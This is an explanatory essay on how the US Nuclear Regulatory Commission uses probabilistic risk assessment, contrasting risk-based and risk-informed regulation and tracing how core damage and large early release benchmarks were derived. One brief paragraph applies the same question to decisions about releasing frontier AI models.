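# Risk-informed and risk-based regulation, and whether AI risk numbers should guide or bind

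## What risk-based and risk-informed regulation mean

Risk-based regulation and risk-informed regulation are two ways for a public authority to use a calculated risk when deciding whether to allow a dangerous activity. A risk-based regulator decides solely by comparing the calculated risk with a numeric limit. A risk-informed regulator weighs the same number together with fixed engineering requirements, backup protections and expert judgment. The standard US definitions come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and whose commissioners settled the definitions in 1999. The NRC's *Draft Terms for Inclusion in RIDM Desktop Glossary* (RIDM stands for risk-informed decision-making) notes that writers often use "risk-based" when they mean "risk-informed".

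The difference matters when the calculated risk and an engineering rule lead to different decisions. Suppose a plant's calculated risk is comfortably below the limit, but the plant lacks a second emergency pump that the rules require. A purely risk-based regulator has no ground for refusing the license, while a risk-informed one can still insist on the pump.

### Risk as three questions

Both approaches need a definition of risk, and the usual one comes from two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An analyst answers by drawing up a table with one row per accident scenario. Each row holds a description $s_i$, a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole table:

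$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Many people define risk more simply as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. In a made-up example, an accident that kills one person every ten years and an accident that kills 10,000 people every 100,000 years both average 0.1 deaths a year, yet few people would regulate them alike. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) adopted the three questions under the name "risk triplet". It was less critical of the older definition than Kaplan and Garrick were, and held that the triplet includes it.

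Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 report that first estimated reactor accident probabilities systematically. Critics argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in the accidents nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the method has this gap but denied that it counts against building reactors, since every alternative also needs a risk analysis, which will have the same gap. They proposed adding a row labelled "other" to the list of scenarios and assigning it a probability from whatever evidence exists, including the fact that nothing in that row has happened yet.

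This is better than ignoring the gap, but a record without accidents is weak evidence about rare events. If unforeseen accidents happened once in 10,000 reactor-years on average (again an illustrative figure), 1,000 reactor-years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time. The "other" row is therefore the least certain number in the table, but it is added to the total in the same way as the rest.

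### Fixed rules, layers and margins

The NRC wrote most of its reactor rules without any such table. It relied on deterministic requirements, which are fixed engineering rules that a plant must meet however likely or unlikely the accident they guard against is calculated to be. Regulators choose a set of "design-basis" accidents, and the designer must show that the plant would withstand each one. In a standard example from the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), the largest pipe carrying reactor coolant breaks completely, and the safety systems must be able to cope.

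A rule of this kind explicitly addresses what can go wrong (the pipe breaks) and the consequences (the core loses coolant, and the emergency systems must limit the harm), but nobody has to state how often such a pipe breaks. Regulators consider likelihood earlier, without putting a number on it, when they decide which accidents belong on the list. The NRC's policy statement *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) mentions that rupture of the reactor vessel was left off because regulators considered it too improbable. The 2013 glossary therefore goes too far where it describes deterministic approaches as taking no account of likelihood, although the same entry acknowledges "implied, but unquantified" probabilities in the choice of accidents.

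The NRC may soon use numbers to help make that choice. In July 2026 it proposed to define design-basis events by the frequency of the fault that starts them, according to staff slides for a public meeting, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Staff expected a final rule in December 2026. An accident's estimated frequency would then help determine the kind of engineering analysis required, so a deterministic requirement would depend on an explicit probability.

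Defense in depth, one of two further ideas in the deterministic tradition, means using successive independent protections so that safety never depends wholly on one of them. For example, three barriers surround a reactor's radioactive material: metal cladding encloses the fuel, the sealed cooling system encloses the cladding, and a containment structure encloses the cooling system. A crack in the cladding alone therefore does not expose the public. The NRC (2016) explained on its blog that the layers are there because knowledge is imperfect. Engineers plan for every accident they can conceive of, but something else may still happen. The 2013 glossary lists four different usages of the term, from the three barriers to plain redundancy, with a note that a formal definition would need the commissioners' approval.

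Safety margin is the distance between the conditions a system is expected to meet and those at which it would fail. If a lift is expected to carry at most one tonne and its cable breaks at ten, the margin is nine tonnes. The margin covers errors in both figures, because the cable may be weaker than its maker believes and someone may overload the lift. Margin makes each protection less likely to fail, while defense in depth provides another protection if one does.

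### The 1995 policy and the 1999 white paper

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a structured calculation of what can go wrong, how often and with what consequences, played only a marginal role in US reactor licensing until 1979, when an accident damaged a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA. In its 1995 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) committed to increasing the use of PRA in all regulatory matters as far as methods and data allow, and in a way that complements the deterministic approach and supports defense in depth. The NRC wanted staff to use PRA to reduce unnecessary conservatism in the rules and, where appropriate, to support new requirements, but existing rules would bind until it revised them. Assessments were to be as realistic as practicable, with supporting data open to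 the public. Staff were also to allow for uncertainty when they used the agency's numeric safety goals to judge whether plants in general needed new requirements.

One public commenter thought the draft policy leaned toward deregulation, while another feared it would add an extra layer of regulation on top of the old one. The commissioners replied that they did not intend to replace defense in depth with PRA. They also pointed out that uncertainty comes from the limits of knowledge and exists under any approach. PRA exposes this uncertainty, whereas the drafters of deterministic rules had tried to cover it with what they hoped was enough conservatism.

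In 1995 the commissioners wrote of "risk-based" initiatives and "risk-based decision-making", although they meant PRA to be one input among several. The NRC tried to clarify the terms in the white paper it issued with a memorandum of March 1, 1999. The paper defined a "risk-based" approach as one in which decision-making is "solely based on the numerical results of a risk assessment". Under a "risk-informed" approach, regulators consider the findings of risk assessments "together with other factors" when they set requirements, so that attention goes to the issues that matter most for public health and safety.

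In 1999, the NRC's commissioners declined to endorse the risk-based approach. They wrote that it relies on PRA results more heavily than is "currently practicable for reactors", because of uncertainties "such as completeness". The old complaint about completeness is that an analysis can omit accidents nobody thought of. The word "currently" suggests that better methods might remove the obstacle. That is plausible for some uncertainties, since more operating data will sharpen an estimate of how often a pump fails. But no amount of pump data can show that a list of scenarios leaves nothing out, so uncertainty about completeness may never go away.

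The commissioners also limited the refusal, adding that it "does not invalidate" probabilistic calculations used to show compliance with particular criteria, such as limits on radiation dose. A calculated number may therefore be binding on a specific criterion, but the overall judgment of safety rests on more than the calculation.

In the white paper's scheme, risk-informed decisions lie on a spectrum between purely deterministic and risk-based ones, and the details of each issue determine where a decision falls. They can relax requirements that are stricter than the risk warrants or tighten ones that are too weak. The term "risk-informed" covers both an agency that bases its decisions almost entirely on the risk number but keeps a single fixed rule and one that follows its old rulebook and looks briefly at the number last, so the label alone doesn't show how much the number counts.

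The staff's draft, the NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1998), contained neither the completeness reason nor the spectrum. Both appear in the copy that Commissioner McGaffigan marked up and attached to his vote, which the agency published in the voting record for the NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Regulation* (1999). He may have written them, though Commissioner Diaz also sent in edits. McGaffigan's copy also has a franker account of the two methods' weaknesses, drawn from a letter by the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. On this account, the main weakness of the traditional rules is that they provide no measure of which parts of a plant matter most for risk, while the main weakness of PRA is incompleteness, meaning that analysts cannot identify every threat or model some of the known ones well. When that uncertainty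 is too large for a decision, regulators can fall back on defense in depth. Unfortunately, the final paper omits this passage, which explains better than the surviving text why anyone would want both methods.

All five commissioners approved the paper, but McGaffigan also voted to disapprove it in part. He wanted to delete two paragraphs on "performance-based" oversight, in which the regulator sets a measurable result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. He did not object to the definitions of risk-based and risk-informed. One of the two paragraphs applied the performance-based idea to inspections, and he feared it would leave inspectors to judge for themselves whether a procedure required by the rules was important. If a required procedure does not matter, he argued, the NRC should change the rule. The other paragraph covered the assessment of plant operators, which he considered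 already performance-based. Chairman Jackson made her approval conditional on deleting the clause about dose limits, but gave no reason on her vote sheet. The final paper kept both paragraphs and the clause.

### One estimate, three regulators

A hypothetical case illustrates the definitions. Analysts estimate that a proposed reactor would have 8 core-damaging accidents per 100,000 years of operation, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 60. The benchmark is 10 per 100,000 years. The central estimate is a fifth below the benchmark, but the top of the range is six times the benchmark.

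A purely deterministic regulator doesn't use risk estimates. She checks whether the plant would withstand each accident on her list, with the required margins and backups. She licenses a plant that passes, even if the estimate is 5 in 10,000, and refuses one that lacks a required backup, however low the estimate.

A risk-based regulator treats 1 in 10,000 as a limit, sees that 8 in 100,000 is lower, and grants the license. The decision is quick and anyone can check it, but it can be reversed without any change to the plant. If the analysts later discover a scenario they had overlooked, with a frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year, the total rises to 11 in 100,000 and the plant fails. Whoever drafts the limit also has to specify whether it applies to the central estimate or the top of the range, because this plant would pass on the first and fail on the second.

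A risk-informed regulator treats the figure of 1 in 10,000 as an acceptance guideline. He compares the estimate with it, and may depart from it if he gives reasons. He starts with the fixed requirements, and a good estimate does not make up for failing them. If the plant meets them, he asks why the range extends so far above the guideline. Perhaps most of the upper end comes from one assumption, that operators will start a backup pump by hand within half an hour. The analysts can rerun the calculation with slower operators. If the result rises above the guideline, he might license the plant on the condition that it has a pump that starts automatically.

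A colleague with the same file might accept the plant as designed because the central estimate is below the guideline and the other protections are sound. Both decisions would fit the 1999 definition. Risk-informed regulation lets regulators consider the evidence and assumptions behind a number, so an applicant cannot predict the decision from the number alone.

Those who oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) now face the same choice. They could let an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster determine by itself whether the developer may release it, or they could weigh that estimate alongside fixed safeguards and judgment. The NRC's worry about completeness seems, if anything, more pressing for AI. Reactor analysts work from known machinery and decades of operating records, while a new AI model has hardly any record, and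 its users keep finding uses for it that nobody had listed.

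## How a nuclear risk estimate is built and how uncertain it is

A PRA produces estimates like the 8 core-damaging accidents per 100,000 years for the hypothetical reactor above. Nobody can observe a frequency that low at a single plant, so analysts estimate it by combining data on smaller events that happen often enough to leave records, such as pumps failing to start, with a model of how the plant works.

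### From a lost power line to a damaged core

Analysts begin with the outcome they want to avoid, which in most reactor studies is core damage. This means the fuel has deteriorated so far that the radioactive material coming out of it could seriously harm the public if it escaped. They then list initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire, an earthquake or the loss of electricity from the grid. Plant records show how often the common ones happen. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff, uses the example of a plant that loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average. For very rare events, analysts rely on statistical and engineering estimates.

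Each initiating event has an event tree, which runs forward in time and splits wherever a protective system could work or fail. If the grid goes down, for example, the tree splits on whether the emergency generators start and, if they do, on whether at least one cooling pump runs. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends with the core either safely cooled or damaged.

In a fault tree, the analyst works backward from one failure in the event tree, say the loss of both cooling pumps, to the combinations of smaller faults that could produce it. Both pumps must fail for cooling to stop, so the analyst joins their failures with "and". Each pump fails if its motor burns out or if a mechanic has left its valve shut, so the analyst joins those faults with "or". Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*,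 pointed out that a real reactor has perhaps billions of such paths, so every study covers a chosen subset. Fault trees also simplify the machinery by classing a valve as either open or closed, when a real valve sometimes leaks.

The probabilities at the bottom of the fault trees come mostly from operating records. Many plants use similar pumps and valves, so analysts can pool their failure data and then adjust the pooled failure rate using each plant's own history.

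People are harder to model. George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, wrote a short defense of PRA, *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003; published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004). He considered the guidance on errors in routine work, such as maintenance, adequate, but not the guidance on errors during an accident, especially when operators do something that makes things worse. PRAs also leave out the ways crews improvise to recover from an accident, so their treatment of people can make the risk estimate too high or too low.

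To get the core damage frequency (CDF), analysts multiply along each damaging sequence and add up the results:

$$\text{CDF} = \sum_j f_j \, p_{j1} \, p_{j2} \cdots$$

Here $f_j$ is the yearly frequency of the initiating event in sequence $j$, and each $p$ is the probability of the next failure given the ones before it. This calculation is a Level 1 PRA. In a Level 2 PRA, analysts model what happens in the containment building after core damage and estimate how often radioactive material escapes. In a Level 3 PRA, they estimate the harm to people outside. Large early release frequency (LERF) is a Level 2 result, which covers only large releases that happen before people nearby are effectively protected, such as by evacuation. Siu and colleagues found a median LERF of about 0.3 per 100,000 reactor-years in recent US estimates, compared with a median CDF of about 5 per 100,000.

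### Two pumps and a shared cause

The words "given the ones before it" matter a great deal. Suppose two identical cooling pumps each fail once in 100 demands (all pump figures here are illustrative). If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands, since $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables the other pump as well. Perhaps the same mechanic fitted the same wrong part to both, or a flood reaches the room they share. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The chance of losing both pumps becomes

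$$(0.9 \times 0.01)^2 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about once in 1,000 demands. The pumps are exactly as reliable as before, one by one, and their individual failure records may look the same. The analyst has changed one assumption and the answer has moved about tenfold.

If the plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, needs one of these pumps each time, and suffers core damage when both fail, this sequence contributes 0.5 accidents per 100,000 years if the pumps fail independently. With the shared cause, it contributes about 5, as much as the CDF of the median US plant. A third identical pump barely helps if the shared cause disables all three, because the chance of losing every pump stays near one in 1,000. A pump of a different design in a different room would help far more.

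Lewis and colleagues found a more extreme case in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). The study team wanted the probability that three adjacent control rods would all fail to enter the core when needed. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the three failed independently, the probability was 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disabled all three, it was 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two and got 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred a later NRC staff analysis, based on one failed test at a German reactor, which gave a probability of shutdown system failure four to five times the study's estimate.

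### What an error band covers

PRA analysts usually distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers fed into the model, such as whether a pump fails once in 100 demands or once in 200. Model uncertainty concerns the model's structure and assumptions, including how to treat failures with a shared cause. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model omits, including accidents that analysts leave out on purpose, such as sabotage. This third kind worried the NRC's commissioners in 1999.

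The error band around a published CDF typically captures only parameter uncertainty. A computer can draw thousands of plausible values for each input and show how much the resulting CDF varies. For model uncertainty, analysts usually rerun the calculation under another assumption and report both results. A major 1990 NRC study, for example, gave separate earthquake results based on two rival sets of hazard estimates. Analysts usually don't quantify completeness uncertainty.

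The uncertainty bands are wide even when they cover only parameter uncertainty. In most of the full-scope studies from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues collected, the 95th percentile was nearly ten times the 5th percentile, or more. Most of the recent US estimates they reviewed had no numerical band, because analysts can meet the current industry standard by describing uncertainty without quantifying it.

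A wide uncertainty band also makes it unclear which single number to quote. Siu and colleagues give an example of a skewed distribution with a 5th percentile of 0.1 and a 95th percentile of 10 per 100,000 reactor-years. Its median is 1.0, but a few very high possible values pull the mean up to 2.7, which is at the 76th percentile. The NRC compares mean estimates with its acceptance guidelines. Using the mean makes some allowance for uncertainty, but only for the uncertainty included in the distribution.

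A risk estimate can leave out large risks. For years, analysts studied reactors running at full power and gave little thought to those running at low power or shut down for refueling. Around 1990, a French study showed that core damage during those periods could, under some conditions, be about as frequent as at full power. Even a carefully calculated error band around the earlier totals would not have revealed this omission.

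### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

Even before the first attempt at this calculation, some people doubted whether anyone could do it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The study team examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to a fleet of 100. Apostolakis summarizes the result as one core-damaging accident every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, far more often than nuclear engineers had assumed. But the team found that such an accident would not always be catastrophic. It also showed that small pipe breaks could matter more than the huge break designers had planned for, and that human error and common-cause failures deserved much more attention.

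The NRC publicized the reassuring part of the study, stating in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a seven-member group in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis and colleagues endorsed event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, because it contained errors in both directions. But they were certain that its error bounds, a factor of 5 either way, were "greatly understated", though they offered no replacement figure. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the inability to quantify common-cause failures. They also found the calculations almost impossible to follow and the executive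 summary a poor description of the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares this review with the electricity industry's own, estimates that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. It also finds the error bars too narrow, by a factor of 13.

Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the Lewis group, went further than the group in a footnote. He doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melt was much rarer than experience had already shown. At the time, that experience was only a few hundred reactor-years without a melt.

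The NRC accepted the review in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on January 18, 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. The statement also supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use the method to rank accident sequences or compare designs where the data allowed, but could not make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision. The staff instructions reflected von Hippel's doubt by requiring a warning about estimates "well below the values set by experience" whenever staff compared nuclear risk with other risks.

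Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island after a cooling malfunction combined with human error. The previous September, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving too little attention to human error and small losses of coolant, both prominent in the study. The accident therefore supports the study's ranking of dangers, but it isn't evidence for or against its estimate of the total risk.

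### Calculated and observed accidents

The world's reactors have now run long enough for a direct comparison. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, several researchers divided the number of past core-damaging accidents by the number of years reactors had operated. Siu and colleagues collected estimates by Cochran, Gallucci, Kaiser, and Lelieveld with two co-authors, and added one for the United States alone.

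| Estimate | Accidents | Reactor-years | Per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011), world | 11 | 14,400 | 80 |
| Cochran (2011), boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 200 |
| Cochran (2012), world, without doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 40 |
| Lelieveld and co-authors (2012), world | 4 | 14,500 | 20, adjusted down from 30 |
| Siu and colleagues, US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 30 |

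Gallucci, who also used data on near misses, estimated 10 for inland US plants and 30 for coastal plants worldwide. Kaiser estimated 20 from three accidents. The PRAs for 61 US reactors gave totals between 0.4 and 10, averaging about 5. Most of the observed rates are four to sixteen times that average.

The estimated accident rate depends heavily on what counts as one accident. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and Cochran treated them as three independent accidents, while Kaiser counted one. As in the two-pump problem, the failures had a common cause, since the same earthquake and tsunami struck all three reactors. Kaiser's choice therefore seems better for estimating how often such accidents begin.

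Siu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that dividing accidents by years treats all reactors as interchangeable. US plants alone differ more than tenfold in calculated CDF, and operators have rebuilt equipment and rewritten procedures after each major accident. The guide is hardly neutral, since Apostolakis started the project as a commissioner to answer critics who had made this comparison. The objection is still a good one, but it is also convenient, because people can say after any accident that their own reactors are different. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists "we don't build our reactors that way" among the common foreign responses to a nuclear accident. The next accident may also begin differently from earlier ones. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl started with faults inside the plant, while Fukushima started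 with an earthquake and tsunami.

By a rough calculation, if every US reactor had always had a CDF of 5 per 100,000 years, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17 percent. One accident is therefore weak evidence against the US calculations. At the same rate, we would expect 0.8 accidents worldwide in 15,400 reactor-years. Cochran's shorter list contains four, even counting Fukushima as a single event, and the chance of four or more would be less than 1 percent. Without Fermi 1, an early sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, the list has three, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent.

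So today's US average almost certainly does not apply to the world's reactors over their whole history. Either many of those reactors were more dangerous than US plants are now, or the US calculations are too low, and the worldwide count does not show which. The first explanation is easy to believe for Chernobyl but harder to believe for Fukushima, because US utilities also run boiling-water reactors with the same types of containment, although cooling systems and sites differ.

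Near misses offer more data. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used them to estimate CDF, mainly for second-generation Western reactors. They found major improvement since Three Mile Island and a recent frequency similar to the figures in current PRAs. This is probably the best evidence that the calculated totals are roughly right for those plants. But the check is only partly independent, because the method uses parts of PRA to judge how close each near miss came to disaster. The same researchers also consider PRA defective for estimating absolute overall risk.

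### Rankings and totals

Apostolakis argued that people perform probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) "to understand how the system can fail and to prioritize the failure modes", and that experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. In one of his examples, engineers using a traditional method on the space shuttle's auxiliary power units had put 106 scenarios on a critical list. A PRA showed that 20 scenarios made up 99 percent of the risk, and two of those were missing from the list. The Reactor Safety Study similarly identified a valve problem as the largest contributor to core melt in the pressurized-water reactor it examined. According to Lewis and colleagues, plants with that problem had dealt with it by 1978.

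The total is weaker because it leaves out every risk the analysis omits. Apostolakis conceded that PRAs handled software failures and design errors badly or not at all, and that they might never include safety culture. The total can also fall because analysts understand the risks better, without any plant becoming safer. *Safety Benefits of Risk Assessment at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Gaertner and True, 2001), an industry paper, reported that average CDF from faults inside US plants fell almost threefold between 1992 and 2000. It credited both physical improvements and "better understanding of risk contributors".

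Critics also doubt comparisons between plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), compared Wolf Creek in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, which were built as identical twins. Some events were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first rated about 13 times more accident-prone than its sister plant Sequoyah, but only about twice as accident-prone after recalculation. Small differences in equipment and operation do matter, but a gap that shrinks so much on recalculation looks more like a difference between analysts, so a ranking of plants by CDF would partly reflect who did the calculations.

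Comparisons within one plant's model are more reliable, because the same errors appear before and after a change and largely cancel. In the two-pump example, adding a third identical pump lowers the CDF by 0.5 per 100,000 years if failures are independent and by 0.4 if a tenth of them share a cause, even though the total CDFs under the two assumptions differ about tenfold. The errors don't cancel when the change affects what the analysts are unsure about, which here is how often the pumps fail from a shared cause. If the owner instead replaces one of the two pumps with an equally reliable model that shares no causes of failure with the other, the calculated benefit is zero under independence and nearly 5 per 100,000 years with the shared cause.

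## How the NRC turned a safety goal into working numbers

The NRC compares real reactors against the benchmark used for the hypothetical reactor above, 10 core-damaging accidents per 100,000 years, which it expresses as a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 10,000 a year. Its staff link that figure to a goal for the health of people living near reactors. The calculation is short, but it depends on a few strong assumptions about what happens after an accident.

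Until the 1980s, US regulators had not officially said how safe a reactor should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define it. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission and an NRC inquiry both told the agency to state its safety philosophy. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted trial goals in 1980. The commissioners proposed their own version in 1982, tested a revised one from 1983, and adopted the final policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, in August 1986.

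### The 1986 goals

The statement has two qualitative goals. First, individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. Second, the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

Because "significant" was vague, the commissioners added two quantitative health objectives (QHOs). Each caps the added risk of death at 0.1 percent of a risk people already face.

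| | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the added risk | Reactor accidents | Plant operation |
| Whose risk | The average person within 1 mile of the site boundary | The population within 10 miles of the site |
| Background risk per year | About 5 in 10,000, from all other accidents | About 2 in 1,000, from all other causes of cancer |
| Objective (0.1 percent of background) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |

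The commissioners chose one mile because calculations showed the highest risk of prompt death there. If nobody lives that close, the analyst assumes someone lives a mile out, so a remote plant can't meet the objective just because it has no neighbors. The 1983 trial version had used 50 miles for cancer, but most of the significant exposure would occur within 10 miles, so averaging over the larger area would have made an accident look less dangerous.

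The commissioners considered 0.1 percent low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, but said that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. A plant can therefore miss an objective without clearly failing the goal behind it.

Both objectives are averages per person. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective measures individual risk, since it does not depend on the number of people affected. A reactor beside a city and one among farms could score the same, although an accident near the city would kill far more people. The second qualitative goal, about risk to society, therefore has no number that measures total harm.

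There is also no number for contaminated land, which NRC staff called a potentially major harm in 1997, citing Chernobyl. In 2000 the staff proposed only a general sentence about the environment, partly because they considered the tools for predicting land contamination too weak. The commissioners rejected the revised policy statement in 2001. After Fukushima they considered economic harm again, and in 2013 they chose to update the agency's cost-benefit guidance instead of setting a new goal.

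### Background risks that move

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, traced the background risks to data from the 1970s, when road deaths made up about half of the accident figure. The objectives follow by multiplication:

$$0.001 \times 5 \times 10^{-4} = 5 \times 10^{-7}, \qquad 0.001 \times 2 \times 10^{-3} = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

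By 2022 the background death rate from accidents had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses, and the rate from cancer had fallen to 1.4 in 1,000. Using the new rates would loosen the first objective by about a third and tighten the second by about 30 percent. A rise in overdose deaths would be an odd reason to let reactors become more dangerous. White doubts that overdoses belong in the calculation, since the objective refers to accidents to which the population is "generally exposed".

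White also wrongly calls the older cancer rate of 2 in 1,000 conservative because it covers every population group. A higher background rate allows a reactor to add more risk, so a low rate would be the cautious choice. In 2022 the rate for women was 1.24 in 1,000, and an objective of 2 in 1 million is 0.16 percent of that.

### From a health objective to an accident frequency

Testing a plant directly against the QHOs requires a Level 3 PRA, which models weather, evacuation and radiation doses. The NRC's staff wanted surrogates, simpler measures of the plant itself that would indicate whether it met the QHOs. They worked backward, asking how often an accident could happen before the neighbors' risk reached the objective. That frequency depends on how likely a neighbor is to die if the accident happens.

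The staff's derivation is in an appendix to the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007), and White reworks it factor by factor. The chances of death come from a Level 3 PRA of one plant, Surry in Virginia. For prompt deaths, the calculation starts from a sum over all the large early releases that could occur:

$$\text{Risk of prompt death} = \sum_i f_i \, c_i$$

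Here $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of release $i$, and $c_i$ is the chance that it kills a given person nearby. The staff replaced the whole sum with a single severe release, in which the containment fails early and badly, before people can leave. The Surry study put the chance of death in that case at about 0.03. The highest large early release frequency (LERF) that still meets the objective is then

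$$\text{LERF} = \frac{5 \times 10^{-7}}{0.03} \approx 1.67 \times 10^{-5},$$

which the staff rounded down to 1 in 100,000 a year.

For cancer, they assumed that the containment fails after people have been able to evacuate, so the release causes only later deaths. They took the chance of a large release after core damage to be 1, meaning that the containment never holds, and the chance that a given person then dies of cancer to be 0.004:

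$$\text{CDF} = \frac{2 \times 10^{-6}}{1 \times 0.004} = 5 \times 10^{-4}$$

They rounded this down to 1 in 10,000 a year. Under the same assumptions, a plant exactly at the LERF benchmark would reach 60 percent of the limit set by the prompt-death objective, and one exactly at the CDF benchmark would reach 20 percent of the limit set by the cancer objective.

The assumptions are very pessimistic for Surry. The release behind the figure of 0.004 had an estimated frequency of less than 1 in a billion a year and contributed about 0.2 percent of the plant's cancer risk. Based on the contributions White lists, Surry's total cancer risk is about 1.6 in a billion a year, less than a thousandth of the objective. Another release in the study had a chance of about 0.034, slightly above the figure of 0.03, and contributed the most to prompt deaths, though White does not class it as early. Using it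 would give a LERF of about 1.5 in 100,000, so the rounding still covers the difference.

The derivation uses the PRA of one plant, Surry, with the omissions that any PRA has. White notes that data from other plants would probably give different limits. People near a larger reactor who were slower to evacuate could face a higher chance of death than people near Surry, and the derivation can't show that the benchmarks would be strict enough there.

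### A benchmark older than its derivation

The CDF benchmark came from proposals made in the early 1980s, not from this calculation. In 1980, according to the NRC's history, the advisory committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 for large-scale fuel melting. In 1981, an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed the same figure for serious core damage, reasoning that an accident like Three Mile Island should happen only about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. The 1983 trial policy included 1 in 10,000 as a design objective for core melt. The commissioners left it out of the 1986 statement, but in 1990 they called a core damage probability below that level "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

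The staff calculated 5 in 10,000 and rounded it down by a factor of five to 1 in 10,000, a number the agency had been using for decades. The derivation shows that this benchmark is strict enough to meet the cancer objective if the Surry figures hold, but not why the benchmark is 1 in 10,000 rather than 3 in 10,000. The advisory committee's 1980 reasoning is more informative on that choice. Given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, the committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that the chance of fuel melting was much lower than 1 in 10,000 a year. It therefore wanted a separate limit on the chance of a large release once fuel had melted.

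The LERF benchmark follows more directly from a health objective. In 1986 the commissioners had suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but they didn't define the term. Staff spent years looking for a definition, then reported in 1993 that any definition would, at that frequency, be several orders of magnitude stricter than the QHOs. The commissioners let them stop. In 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, introduced the idea of a large *early* release. NRC staff proposed a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for such releases in 1997, because existing PRAs indicated that this frequency would meet the prompt-death objective without being unduly strict.

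### What surrogates gain and lose

EPRI describes estimating risk against the QHOs as more complex and resource-intensive than using the surrogates, CDF and LERF. An engineer can calculate CDF without knowing the wind direction or how fast a town can evacuate, and can see which pump or valve to improve. Using two surrogates also protects defense in depth, because with a single health number a designer could offset a weak containment with a very reliable cooling system. In 1993, the advisory committee recommended separate objectives for core damage and containment failure, partly to prevent this.

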